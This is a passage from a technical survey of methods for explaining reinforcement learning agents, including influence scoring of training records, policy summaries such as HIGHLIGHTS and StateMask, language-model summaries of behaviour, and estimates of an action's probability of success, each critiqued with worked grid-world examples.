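The unit of attribution is one record in the buffer. In the standard tasks, a round consists of 2,048 records. Each record contains the state, the action and the reward, along with three computed numbers: the log-probability the policy assigned to the action, the estimated value of the state, and the *advantage*. The advantage, written Â, estimates how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and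 limits how much the policy can change in one round.

A record affects the agent first through the update, then through the data the updated agent collects. The second effect is hard to calculate because the agent samples its actions at random. The study avoids this difficulty by scoring records only within their own round, while the buffer stays fixed.

A score needs a *target function*, a number that expresses what the user wants explained. The study uses two:

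f_action = log π(a | s)

f_return = average of log π(a | s) × Â(s, a) over the buffer

The first helps explain why the agent has become more likely to take action a in state s. The second is a proxy for the agent's overall performance.

Training moves the network's parameters θ a small step along the gradient of the training objective L, which is the direction in which L rises fastest. A step of size η on record z changes θ by η∇L(z), and so changes the target by about η × ∇f · ∇L(z). Leaving out η and adding up the round's steps gives the influence score of record i:

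Iᵢ = Σ ∇f(θⱼ) · ∇L(θⱼ, zᵢ),

where j runs over the update steps that use the record. A positive score means that the record pushed the target up. This is an adaptation of TracIn, an older method for ordinary machine learning. A cheaper version calculates both gradients once, at the start of the round, when ∇L(z) is simply the advantage times the gradient of log π(a | s).

For an example with two records, suppose the robot on the nine-cell floor chooses between up and right at the start. Its policy has one parameter θ, and it goes up with probability 1 / (1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0, this probability is 0.5, the gradient of log π(up) is 0.5, and the gradient of log π(right) is −0.5.

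| Record | Advantage | ∇L | Score for "up" (∇f = 0.5) | Score for return (∇f = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: went up | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| B: went right | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.005 |

Retraining is easy here, so we can check the score. One step of size 1 on both records moves θ to 0.1 and log π(up) to −0.644. Without B, θ moves to 0.2 and log π(up) to −0.598. Removing B raises the target by 0.046, close to the 0.05 that B's score predicts.

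The last column shows a weakness of the return target. Its gradient at the start of the round, 0.05, is the average of the two records' gradients, 0.2 and −0.1. Record B counts as harmful because its gradient has the opposite sign to the buffer's average, even though going right on this floor is as good as going up. The team replies that single records are noisy, but the buffer as a whole points in the right direction as long as PPO is improving the agent. Their results are consistent with this. In a highway driving task, standard training made the agent worse in the ninth round, and filtering based on these scores also tended to lower the return in that round.

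### What filtering out harmful records achieves

The lowest-scoring records in FrozenLake tend to have wrong advantages. The team estimated the true advantages by averaging many actual outcomes and found that a large share of the recorded advantages had the opposite sign, so PPO was reinforcing moves away from the goal.

The most influential records also change during training. When a driving agent was learning to slow down behind another car, the top records early on were any in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, whatever the traffic. Later, they came from similar situations, with a car close ahead. Towards the end, most scores were near zero and dominated by noise. The method can therefore explain how a behaviour forms, but the last buffer gives little information about why a fully trained agent has it.

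The team then used the return scores to train better agents with *iterative influence-based filtering*, which drops some of the negative-scoring records in each round before the update. Across six standard tasks, it needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary PPO, and 29% to 72% less computing time to match its peak. Scoring took at most a quarter of a second per round, compared with two to five seconds for the update. Dropping records at random made training worse than dropping none, so the gains did not come from having less data.

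The team also trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to write less toxic text. With about half of the records filtered out, the model matched the results of standard training in a third of the rounds and a sixth of the time.

These gains are somewhat overstated, because the team tried several filtering rates in each environment and reported the best. Removing every negative-scoring record was often worse than removing a few. In LunarLander, a simulated moon landing, removing all of them saved 9% of rounds on average, while removing an eighth saved 28%. This is probably because influences are not additive, so two records may each look harmful even though the agent still needs one of them. Filtering also tests only the return scores. The action scores, which would explain a particular decision, had no comparable test.

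### Influence beyond one round

*RL-IF*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, found that a score limited to one round can have the wrong sign. In LunarLander, some records that steadied the lander looked harmful within their round but improved the agent later. The study defines a record's influence as how much the target changes at the end of training if one update omits the record and all later rounds run again with newly collected data.

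Rerunning training for every record would be too expensive, so the method estimates how a small initial change in the parameters, Δ, passes through each later update:

Δ after the update = A × Δ before the update + B × Δ at the start of the round.

The matrix A describes how the update shrinks or stretches the change, and B adds the effect of the changed policy collecting different data. The B term is absent in the round that contains the record because the agent has already collected the buffer.

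To test these estimates, the team removed subsets of records over two rounds, retrained, and calculated the rank correlation between predicted and observed effects, where 1 would be perfect. In Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, the correlation was 0.06 for TracIn and 0.19 for the new method. In HalfCheetah, it was 0.14 for TracIn and 0.22 for the new method. The new method does better, but it still predicts the results of retraining poorly.

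They work better as a filter. Training with them needed 43% less data on average than standard PPO, measured in episodes, and reached higher peak rewards. Computing time did not always fall, and in FrozenLake it rose by 16%. The older filter raised it by 33%, although it had cut it by 31% in its own study. The two studies used different versions of PPO and measured time differently, so the speed gains evidently depend on the set-up.

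Leaving out the B term made almost no difference to the correlations, so the change in later data seemed to matter little. This may not hold over longer training. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, separates two ways of leaving out an experience. One replays the later data exactly as recorded, and the other lets the changed learner collect new data. Suppose the robot goes right in its first episode, falls into the lava, and takes the upper route from then on. If we delete the fall and replay the later episodes, the robot still learns to go up, so the fall seems irrelevant. But a robot that hadn't learned from the fall might have gone right again.

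Rege proves that replay cannot in general show what the changed learner would have done, even if we know how it would respond to every possible recording. In one example, where the learner chooses between two options with random rewards, the two methods give influences of opposite sign. Logged data are enough in the special case where the learner affects later data only through known action probabilities and the log covers the actions the changed learner would take.

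### Replaying a driving agent's mistakes

Replay does have the advantage of being exact. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, used it on a simulated car that learned by Q-learning with a table of values instead of a neural network. They logged every update, so they could rerun the log from the same starting table without training noise. They studied "bad experiences", which are recorded steps that include an event such as leaving the road or touching the lane edge. In one rerun they deleted these steps, and in another they kept them but removed the penalties.

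On the full route, the original agent reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions, and both altered agents failed from all 40. Bad experiences made up 22% of the updates in that stage, so deleting all of them is a drastic change, and the test of single decisions is more informative. The team picked 47 decisions that an altered agent made shortly before failing and that the original agent would have made differently. In 46 cases, they found a small group of bad experiences without which the original agent would have made the failing choice too. For 25 decisions, removing one experience was enough to change the choice.

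In one case, the agent braked and steered left at a junction when it could have driven straight on. In episode 435 it had driven straight on from the same state and left the road. The log shows how much that single step mattered:

| Change to episode 435's step | Value of braking left minus value of driving straight |
|---|---|
| none | 6.14 |
| penalty removed | 0.48 |
| step deleted | −1.49 |

Most of the difference comes from the penalty, but removing it alone would not have changed the decision.

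Irfan and colleagues also deleted equal numbers of bad experiences at random from elsewhere in the log, and the decision never changed. This is expected when an agent stores its values in a table, since each update changes only one entry. In a more informative control, they deleted ordinary, unpenalized experiences of the rejected action in the same state. This changed 6 of 26 decisions, so the bad experiences were not always the whole reason. Because the log stays fixed, the results do not show how the car would have explored without its accidents.

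### Cost and retraining checks

| Method | What it removes or scores | Main cost | Check by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rishav and colleagues | nothing; it compares the action with imitators | one imitator per behaviour | none in the preprint |
| *TREX* | one cluster of 20-step pieces | one training run per cluster and preference | every score comes from retraining a copy |
| *A Snapshot of Influence* | scores single records by their gradients | per round, up to 0.25 seconds in the six standard tasks and about 2 seconds for the language model | removal of low-scoring groups |
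| *RL-IF* | scores one use of a record across several rounds | extra gradient calculations and a second pass of training when filtering | removal of subsets; correlation about 0.2 |
| Irfan and colleagues | a few recorded steps, or only their penalties | repeated replay of the log | exact replay, without new exploration |

TREX needed 15 training runs for HalfCheetah alone: 12 for the clusters and one full copy for each of three preferences. It reports one result per run and does not measure how much the results would vary if training were repeated. Gradient scores take little enough computation to cover every record, but they need a further test before a user can rely on them to explain a single decision. A practical compromise would be to use the scores to choose a few suspect records, then retrain repeatedly without them and compare the results with those from removing random records.

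## Which moments of an agent's behaviour best show how it acts?

Trajectory attribution is used to find which recordings shaped an agent's decision. Recordings can also serve as evidence of what an agent does. A clip of the robot walking around the lava shows that it avoids lava, whatever experience taught it to, and the clip can come from an episode that the agent never trained on.

Few people have time to watch hundreds of episodes, and much of the footage is uneventful. A *policy summary* is a small selection of an agent's behaviour, meant to show a person how the agent generally acts, but it is hard to decide what to include.

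### States where the choice matters

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select the states where a wrong action would cost the agent most. They define the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).

Two cells of the nine-cell floor show how this works. The values assume the best possible policy and a discount factor of 0.9.

| State | Up | Down | Left | Right | Importance |
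|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.458 | 0.312 | 0.312 | 0.458 | 0.146 |
| Top middle | 0.8 | −1 | 0.62 | 1 | 2 |

At the start, the robot's worst mistake is wasting a move against the wall. In the top middle cell, one move reaches the goal and another ends in the lava, so a summary would show this cell first.

The algorithm saves a clip around each important state, because a single frame would mean little. In the published experiments, it ran the agent 50 times and kept five clips of 40 steps, each ending ten steps after the important state. When a new state was more important than the least important saved state, its clip replaced that state's clip. Important states often resemble one another, so the clips can look alike. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, therefore compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary and keeps the more important of the two.

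The formula fails when the worst action is one the agent would never take. Suppose the robot walks down a long corridor with lava along one side. Going forward is worth about 0.3 and stepping sideways into the lava is worth −1, so every cell has an importance of about 1.3. At a junction further on, the best turn is worth 0.8 and the worst 0.3, so its importance is only 0.5. The summary fills up with clips of the robot walking straight ahead and leaves out the junction, where it had a real choice. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness for tasks with many possible actions, and suggest using the variance of the Q-values instead.

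The Q-values also come from the agent itself. A robot that has not yet learned about lava gives the fatal step into it about the same value as any other step, so the gap between Q-values is small where the robot is most dangerous. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out a further problem with using summaries to compare agents: two agents may agree on which states are important and act alike in them, so their summaries can look similar even if one agent is far better overall.

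Amir and Amir tested their HIGHLIGHTS summaries in 2018 on three agents that played Ms. Pac-Man. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes and scored about 2,260, 2,730 and 3,830 points on average. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and picked the agent they would want to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. With HIGHLIGHTS, the odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high as with the first clips of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips.

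The first clips were most misleading for the two agents that differed most, possibly because the best agent took more risks early in the game. The advantage over random clips was clear only for the middle pair in this experiment, but it held for all three pairs when the team added data from a second experiment with 48 people. In that second experiment, the diverse variant helped most with the hardest pair. Participants often mentioned seeing a ghost eat the weaker agent in its summary.

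People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. For the middle pair, they chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers do not know what a short summary has left out. The selection can also mislead viewers about how often situations occur, since a rare emergency gets as much time as a daily routine. The team recommends telling viewers how likely each situation is.

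### The decisive steps of one episode

To understand why an agent won or lost a particular game, a user needs to know which steps decided the outcome. A summary of the agent's general behaviour does not provide this information.

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains a second model on recorded episodes of the agent to predict the final reward from the steps. This model combines a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a result from similar past cases, with a predictor simple enough to show which steps it relied on, and those steps count as important. But a step can predict the outcome without causing it. If a chess player tends to offer a draw in lost positions, the offer predicts a bad result even though an earlier blunder caused it.

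Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, list two further weaknesses of EDGE: it copes badly with long episodes, and it needs a new model for every new trajectory. Their own method intervenes in the agent's behaviour. They train a second network, the mask, which watches the same states as the agent and outputs 0 or 1 at each step. After a 0, the agent acts as usual. After a 1, a random different action replaces the agent's choice. The mask learns by reinforcement learning to make

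|expected reward of the masked agent − expected reward of the original agent|

as small as possible. A mask that always output 0 would achieve this trivially, so training also requires it to interfere with a minimum share of steps. The probability that it leaves the agent alone in a state is the importance of that state.

On the nine-cell floor, replacing "up" at the start with a random other action lowers the expected value by about 0.10. Replacing "right" in the top middle cell lowers it by 0.86, because one of the three alternatives leads into the lava. The mask would therefore learn to replace the robot's action at the start and keep its action next to the goal. In the arcade game Pong, the mask replaced the agent's actions while the ball was moving away from the agent's paddle and kept them when the ball was about to arrive.

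StateMask needs only the agent's observations and actions, whereas HIGHLIGHTS also needs Q-values. StateMask does not solve the corridor problem, because one random move in three still ends in the lava. It can also miss steps that can substitute for each other. If the robot can correct its course at either of two points, the mask can disrupt one and leave the other alone, and the first will look unimportant, as redundant clusters of training data do. Cheng and colleagues also note that a good step and a bad step in the same episode may cancel each other out.

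Across ten games, the mask changed the agent's expected reward by 5% on average and by 15% at most. To test whether the remaining steps mattered, the team found the stretch of each episode that an explanation rated most important, forced the agent to act randomly there, and measured the change in the final reward. The *fidelity score* compares this change d with the largest possible change, and the length l of the stretch with the length L of the episode:

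fidelity = log(d / d_max) − log(l / L).

The score is highest when a short stretch of the episode has a large effect. For example, if taking random actions during a tenth of the episode causes half of the largest possible change, the score is log(0.5) − log(0.1) = 1.61.

StateMask had the highest fidelity in every game. But the test favours StateMask, because it measures the effect of random actions, which is what the mask learned to predict. The comparison is also weak evidence about HIGHLIGHTS, because the baseline the paper attributes to it ranks states by value, whereas HIGHLIGHTS ranks them by the gap in value between actions. These rankings can differ because a state next to the goal can have a high value whatever the agent does.

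An attack on the agents gave similar results. For each method, the team disrupted the 10% of steps in each game that the method chose. In Pong, disrupting StateMask's steps lowered the agent's winning rate by 85 percentage points, compared with 63 for EDGE's. In the board game Connect 4, the drops were nearly equal, at 35 points for StateMask and 33 for EDGE.

The team also showed 41 people videos with the critical steps marked and asked which method best matched their intuition. StateMask got 71% of the votes for a near-optimal agent and 59% for a weaker one. The vote measured how plausible viewers found the explanations but didn't test whether they could predict the agent's next move.

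### Training again from the decisive steps

If the selected steps decide the outcome, practising them should improve the agent. StateMask's developers first tried restarting training only from critical states, but this sometimes made agents worse because they practised too narrow a range of situations.

*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) mixes the two kinds of starting point. For some episodes, chosen at random, the program replays the agent's behaviour up to the most critical step and starts training there. The other episodes begin in the usual place. To encourage exploration, the agent also earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Performance was best when a quarter or half of the episodes began at critical steps.

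RICE uses a simpler mask than StateMask. It assumes that random actions never do better than the trained agent on average, so the masked agent cannot beat the original. The mask can therefore be trained to maximise the agent's reward, plus a small bonus for each step where it replaces the agent's action with a random one. This cut training time by 17% on average compared with StateMask, with similar fidelity.

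The table gives average results for four of the eight main tasks. Higher is better, including for the negative scores.

| Task | Before | Ordinary further training | Critical states only | RICE with random steps | RICE with critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −23.6 | −27.0 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
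| Evading a malware detector (%) | 42.2 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 48.6 | 57.5 |

The column with random steps matters most for judging the explanations. It shows results from the same training procedure started from arbitrary states the agent has visited, so any gain over these results must come from choosing better steps. The gain is large in driving and network defence. For Hopper, it is 15 points, less than the variation between runs, so the choice of steps made little difference there.

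A decisive step can still be useless for training. The robot's last move before the goal decides the outcome, but the robot learns nothing by repeating a move it already makes correctly. Cheng and colleagues suggest filtering out states where the agent already chooses the best action. RICE also needs a simulator that can restart from any chosen step, and an agent that already visits most of the useful states. If the agent has never come near the goal, its recordings contain no decisive step worth practising.

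### Ranking whole trajectories

Some questions are about a complete route, such as why a robot took one path and not another. *Know your Trajectory* (Clifford F, Jay and colleagues, 2025) ranks whole trajectories and then compares the chosen one with alternatives.

They start from the importance formula that HIGHLIGHTS uses and multiply it by a second term, R, which is meant to measure how strongly the agent is heading for its goal. They tried several versions of R, including one based on how decisively the policy prefers one action. The best version divides the value of the current state, V(s), by the value of the final state:

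I(s, a) = [max Q(s, a′) − min Q(s, a′)] × |V(s) / V(final state)|.

The score of a trajectory is the average of I over its steps. The team selects the trajectory with the best outcome from among the highest-scoring ones. At each step of that trajectory, they make the agent take a different action and then let it continue with its own policy. If all the resulting paths are worse, the team concludes that the original path was the right one.

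The team tested the method on trajectories from throughout training, which included both good and bad attempts. In LunarLander, the five trajectories ranked highest by the new score had an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. With the importance formula from HIGHLIGHTS alone, the top five averaged 117 and all ran to the limit of 1,000 steps. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, the difference was tiny, at 68.8 steps compared with 70.0. In both tasks, all the forced alternatives to the new score's chosen trajectory were worse, while some alternatives to the HIGHLIGHTS formula's choice were better.

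These results show that the score can find successful attempts, but sorting the recordings by the rewards they contain would find the best ones directly, without an explanation method. Selecting a trajectory for its outcome also makes the alternatives likely to look worse. Many alternatives may be the same route with one wasted move. If the robot has to bump into a wall before carrying on, its path is longer, but the user learns nothing about the other way round the lava.

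Both factors in the formula depend only on the state, not on the action taken, so lingering in an important state can raise the average score. For example, the four steps of the robot's direct route along the top of the floor score 0.07, 1.00, 0.27 and 2.00, with an average of 0.84. These scores use the top middle cell as the final state, because an episode has no value left once it has ended. If the robot bumps into the top wall just before the goal, it adds another step worth 2.00, and the average rises to 1.07. The simpler formula has the same flaw, which may partly explain why it favoured landings that dragged on until time ran out.

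The second factor also gives odd results when all rewards are negative. In Acrobot, the agent loses a point on almost every step, so states far from the goal have large negative values. The formula as printed drops the minus sign, which gives these states more weight than states close to the goal.

Clifford F and colleagues concede that the method gives less insight into a fully trained agent, because such an agent's trajectories are nearly all equally good. They propose looking instead for a few critical states within one trajectory, as HIGHLIGHTS and StateMask do. The limitation matters because people usually have to decide whether to use an agent once it is fully trained. Trajectories from early in training can mislead them, since they show what an unfinished policy did.

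### Putting the agent in unfamiliar states

All of these selections come from situations the agent meets in its usual environment. A robot that always starts at the bottom left and takes the upper route never visits the bottom right corner, so clips from its ordinary episodes cannot show what it would do if someone moved it there.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022), Frost, Watkins and colleagues steer the agent into a wider range of states, including ones it has not seen before, then let it act and show the result to the user. This is meant to help a developer judge whether the agent will cope when conditions change. In their user study, people did better with this method than with the alternatives on one of two tasks that involved judging agents. That is only partial support, but the method shows how an agent acts in unfamiliar states,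 which ordinary highlights cannot. The user still has to decide which of those states are realistic, because a failure in a situation that never occurs is no reason to reject an agent.

### Summaries written by language models

Viewers of videos have to find the pattern themselves. Since 2025, researchers have used large language models to read many trajectories and describe the pattern. In *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), a program first describes each observation and action in a sentence, for example that a locked door is ahead and the agent moves forward. It adds the rewards and sends the text to GPT-4-turbo, with a description of the task and instructions for writing a summary. If the text is too long, the language model summarises it in parts and then summarises those summaries.

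The model writes several versions, and the program converts each into an embedding. The program selects a version at a moderate distance from the average embedding, on the theory that the closest versions are too general and the furthest too specific. This evens out differences in wording but does not check facts, so a mistake that appears in every version will also appear in the final summary.

Admoni and colleagues tested the method on nine agents, seven in small grid-worlds and two in Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools. For one agent that could see only a three-by-three area, the summary described a habit of moving forward to an obstacle and then turning, keeping to the right-hand wall. For an agent that acted at random in the same task, it described unstructured behaviour and doors being opened and closed for no purpose. The random agent is a useful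 control because a language model could write "the agent heads for the key" from the task description alone. Its summary suggests that the model was using the recordings.

To check accuracy, the team recruited graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning as experts. Each watched a two-minute video of an agent and wrote a summary. The team split the expert's summary and the language model's summary into separate claims. A claim scored 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match. *Recall* is the share of the expert's claims that the model also made. If an expert makes four claims and the model matches two fully and one partly, recall is 2.5 / 4, or 0.625. *Precision* is the share of the model's claims that the experts support. To measure this, the experts also judged any of the model's claims that they had not made themselves.

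Across eight agents, mean recall was 0.840 and mean precision 0.839. Recall for individual agents ranged from 0.69 to 0.93, and precision from 0.77 to 0.93. All the experts rejected the claim that an agent often checked for walls around it.

These scores measure agreement with people who watched the agent, which is weaker evidence than agreement with the policy itself. In the grid-worlds, the model was given 50 episodes, while each expert had seen two minutes of video. An expert might reject a true claim about something rare, or accept a false one because it sounds reasonable. Showing experts the model's claims also encourages them to agree. A few claims could be checked directly. For instance, one agent was summarised as usually finishing in 15 to 25 steps, and its average over 500 episodes was 20.25.

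In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the written summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. But participants did about equally well with either format when they had to work out which of three agents a summary described. The first version of the paper, *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), gives p-values of 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39 for the differences on the three questions, all well above the usual threshold of 0.05. One participant liked that the text explained why an agent turned at odd corners. But the language model was given only descriptions of what the agent saw and did, so its explanation was a guess from behaviour, like a viewer's own guess but worded more confidently. In *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (2026), Admoni acknowledges that faithfulness gets harder to assess as summaries become more abstract and fluent.

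Predicting an agent's decisions is a stricter test because predictions can be right or wrong. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) train a language model to write explanations, using feedback from other AI models as the reward. People and language models predicted the agent's decisions more accurately from these explanations than from those written by models trained with standard methods. The test is informative only if the explanation does not give away the answer, and even then it measures how useful the explanation is rather than how faithfully it describes the agent's decision-making.

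Counts could replace many claims in a written summary. To test the claim that an agent turns right at obstacles, for example, a program can find every obstacle in the log and report how often the agent turned right. This would show whether the habit is real and how strong it is, but not why the agent has it.

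## How likely is an action to succeed, and what does the agent expect to happen?

If a log of an agent's past episodes records how each one ended, a program can use it to estimate the *probability of success*, which is the chance of reaching the goal after taking a given action in a given state.

Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew (2019), in *Memory-Based Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, estimated an action's probability of success by counting successes in the agent's log, or episodic memory. Cruz and colleagues later added two methods meant to use less memory. One learns a second table alongside the Q-values, and the other uses a logarithm to convert the Q-values into a probability.

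### Counting successes

The program keeps two totals for every pair of state and action. Each time the agent takes action a in state s, the program adds one to the total T(s, a) and writes the pair on a list. If the episode ends at the goal, the program goes back through the list and adds one to the success total S(s, a) for each entry. The estimate is

P(s, a) = S(s, a) / T(s, a).

Suppose the robot on the nine-cell floor has completed four episodes.

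| Episode | Moves | End |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up, right | lava |
| 2 | right, up | lava |
| 3 | up, up, right, right | goal |
| 4 | left (into the wall), up, up, right, right | goal |

The starting cell then has these totals:

| Action | Times taken | Successes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Left | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Down | 0 | 0 | none |

"Left" only bumps the robot into the wall, but it gets the best estimate because the one episode that included it happened to succeed. "Right" looks hopeless, although the lower route is as safe as the upper one. More episodes would correct both estimates, but only if the robot keeps trying those actions, and a trained robot rarely does. An explanation should therefore give the number of tries along with the percentage.

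Cruz and colleagues give the memory use as s × a × l × n, for s states, a actions and n episodes of average length l. That seems too high for their published algorithm, which clears the list at the start of each episode and keeps only the totals. The nine-cell floor needs 56 totals and one short list, however many episodes the robot completes. The method's main limitation is that it needs states to recur. Two camera images are almost never identical, so nearly every total would be 0 or 1.

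The counts also lag behind the agent's current performance, because early training episodes have as much weight as recent ones. Suppose the robot went up from the start 100 times early in training and reached the goal 20 times, but has reached it every time since. After 100 of these later tries, the estimate is 120 / 200, or 60%. After 900 of them, it is 920 / 1,000, or 92%, though the current policy never fails. Counting only recent episodes or running the finished policy afresh would reduce the lag, but both leave fewer episodes to count.

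### Learning the probability beside the Q-values

The second method keeps a table of *P-values*, one for each pair of state and action, and corrects it after every move:

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α × [φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)].

Here φ is 1 if the move completes the task and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the action the agent takes next. If the move ends the episode, the next P-value counts as 0. The update has the same form as the one for Q-values, but it has no discount factor and does not use the rewards. Taking a long route to the goal or rescaling the rewards therefore does not lower the estimate.

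This is a sound way to learn a probability, since the chance of success now equals the average chance one move later. The table converges to the true values if the policy stays fixed, the agent keeps trying every action, and the learning rate shrinks slowly. Cruz and colleagues used a constant learning rate of 0.3, so each update keeps 70% of the old value. That lets the estimate follow a changing policy but also makes it fluctuate more. If an action has a P-value of 0.9 and the next try leads straight into the lava, the value drops to 0.63.

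The table has s × a entries, as many as the Q-table. An agent that takes camera images as input needs a second neural network instead of this table.

### Converting Q-values with a logarithm

The third method stores nothing extra. It starts from the case where the only reward, R, comes at the goal. A Q-value is then about R × γⁿ, where n is the number of steps by which the discount has shrunk the reward. Solving for n gives the distance to the goal, n = log(Q / R) / log γ. Cruz and colleagues convert this distance into

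P = (1 − σ) × [½ × log₁₀(Q / R) + 1],

where σ is the proportion of moves that chance can divert. They set results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. The ½ and the 1 do not come from probability theory. The team chose them to put the results in a plausible range and to match the shape of the other two estimates.

The formula therefore measures distance, but a long route is not necessarily risky. The table shows the formula's results for a discount factor of 0.9, a final reward of 1 and no diverted moves.

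| Situation | True chance | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Certain success in 10 steps | 100% | 77% |
| Certain success in 20 steps | 100% | 54% |
| Certain success in 44 steps or more | 100% | 0% |
| Even chance on the last move, failure costs nothing | 50% | 85% |
| Even chance on the last move, failure costs 1 | 50% | 0% |

Changing the discount factor to 0.99 would raise the first estimate from 77% to 98%, although the robot would behave exactly the same.

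The confusion can reverse the meaning of an explanation. Suppose a robot can take a safe route of ten steps or a short cut of two steps that succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise ends the episode without reward. The safe route is worth 0.35 and the short cut 0.49, so the robot takes the short cut. The formula gives P-values of 84% for the short cut and 77% for the safe route, but accurate values would be 60% and 100%. From the formula's values, a user would conclude that the robot had chosen the safer option, when it had chosen the riskier one.

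This fault is built into the method because the logarithm rises with the Q-value. The action with the highest Q-value therefore always gets the highest estimate, and the explanation always supports an agent that picks that action. The original method of Cruz and colleagues avoids the confusion by reporting the number of moves to the goal separately.

The formula also fails for negative Q-values, because they have no logarithm. On the longer grid described earlier, a robot nine moves from the goal has a Q-value of about −0.14, so the formula gives no answer even though the robot always arrives. It also gives no answer for the Q-value of −0.181 that Cruz and colleagues contrast with a 73.6% chance of success. That percentage came from counting, according to Cruz's *Explainable Robotics Systems in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2023).

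The correction for chance is crude as well. In the slippery cell of the nine-cell floor, "right" succeeds nine times in ten and has a Q-value of 0.8. The formula gives a 95% chance of success without the correction and 86% with σ at 0.1. The corrected figure is too low because the Q-value already reflects the slips.

### A comparison in six rooms

Cruz and colleagues compared the three methods on a simulated robot that starts in one room and must reach a table in another. Two mirror-image routes lead there, each through two rooms with an exit that ends the attempt. The robot can take the left door, take the right door or stay where it is. It earns +1 for reaching the table and −1 for leaving through an exit. They trained 20 agents for 300 episodes each and averaged the results.

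After 50 episodes, the count-based estimates of the probability of success from the starting position were 48% for going left, 70% for going right and 64% for staying. The left and right routes are equally good, so the gap between them reflects only which one the agents had explored more, yet a robot could cite these figures to justify going right. In a second version, where chance diverted one move in ten, the preference reversed, with 69% for left, 51% for right and 59% for staying. By the end of training, the three actions had similar estimates in both versions. A robot that stays in the room can still reach the table later, so the probability of success does not account for wasted time.

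The team then measured how much the two newer methods differed from the counts. As a control, it added random noise to the counts. The table gives the square roots of the published mean squared errors, in percentage points.

| Version | Method | Left | Right | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chance | P-values | 10.8 | 10.5 | 13.3 |
| No chance | Logarithm | 9.7 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| No chance | Noisy counts | 13.7 | 15.7 | 15.0 |
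| One move in ten diverted | P-values | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.7 |
| One move in ten diverted | Logarithm | 7.6 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| One move in ten diverted | Noisy counts | 16.5 | 12.9 | 14.8 |

The logarithm comes closest to the counts everywhere, and in one case the P-values do slightly worse than noise. This does not make the logarithm the better estimate, because the team shaped the formula to resemble the other methods and the task is too short to expose its main fault. The table is only three moves from the start, so the formula would still give an estimate of 95% for a robot that always takes the shortest route.

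The counts are also a poor standard because they include the agent's early failures, so they lag behind as the agent improves. An accurate estimate of its current chance of success will therefore differ from them. In the stochastic version, the P-values ended slightly above the counts. Cruz and colleagues attribute this to the missing discount factor, but the lag could also explain it.

In the version with chance, the team also looked at a room where the left door is an exit. After 300 episodes, the estimated chances of success for going left were 5% from the counts, 15% from the P-values and 23% from the logarithm. Under the task's rules, that door takes the robot out nine times in ten, so the true chance cannot exceed 10%, and both newer methods overstated it. For the right door, the three estimates were much closer in proportion, at 87%, 94% and 86%. The methods therefore agreed least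 about the dangerous action, where a user most needs an accurate figure.

### An arm that sorts objects

In another task, a simulated robot arm sees a table through a camera and has to sort six objects onto two side tables. Counting is impractical here, and P-values would need a second network, so the team used only the logarithmic formula. The arm gets a reward of 0.4 for each of the first five objects it sorts correctly and 1 for the last, for a maximum of 3. Sorting an object wrongly gives a reward of -1 and ends the episode. After 300 episodes, the formula gave a 59% chance of success for grabbing an object at the start and 38% for moving left. The team suggests that the robot could explain its choice by saying that grabbing gives it a 59% chance of sorting all the objects.

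The Q-values do not support that claim, because they also include the rewards for unfinished runs. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.9, and ignoring a small penalty for slow runs, an arm that sorted one object every three moves would get 52% if it always sorted only one object and 64% if it always sorted only two. It would never finish the task in either case, yet the reported 59% lies between these scores. If it sorted all six objects every time, it would still get only 79%.

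A program could easily measure the real probability of success by starting the trained arm a hundred times with each first action and counting the complete runs, but Cruz and colleagues report no such check.

### Negative values and endless tasks

Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022), in *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, adapted the formula to negative Q-values. In each state, they rescale the values so that the lowest one observed there becomes a small positive number and the highest becomes the full reward. They tested this on a simulated drone that searches for a mailbox in a 40-metre square. Near the bottom-right corner, the estimated probability of success was about 97% for moving left and about 88% for moving right. Moving left scored higher, as expected, because most mailboxes are in that direction.

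But rescaling discards information needed to estimate a probability. If an agent fails at everything and its Q-values in some state have ranged from −90 to −80, an action valued at −80 gets 100%. Schroeter and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may get high figures without having learned its task.

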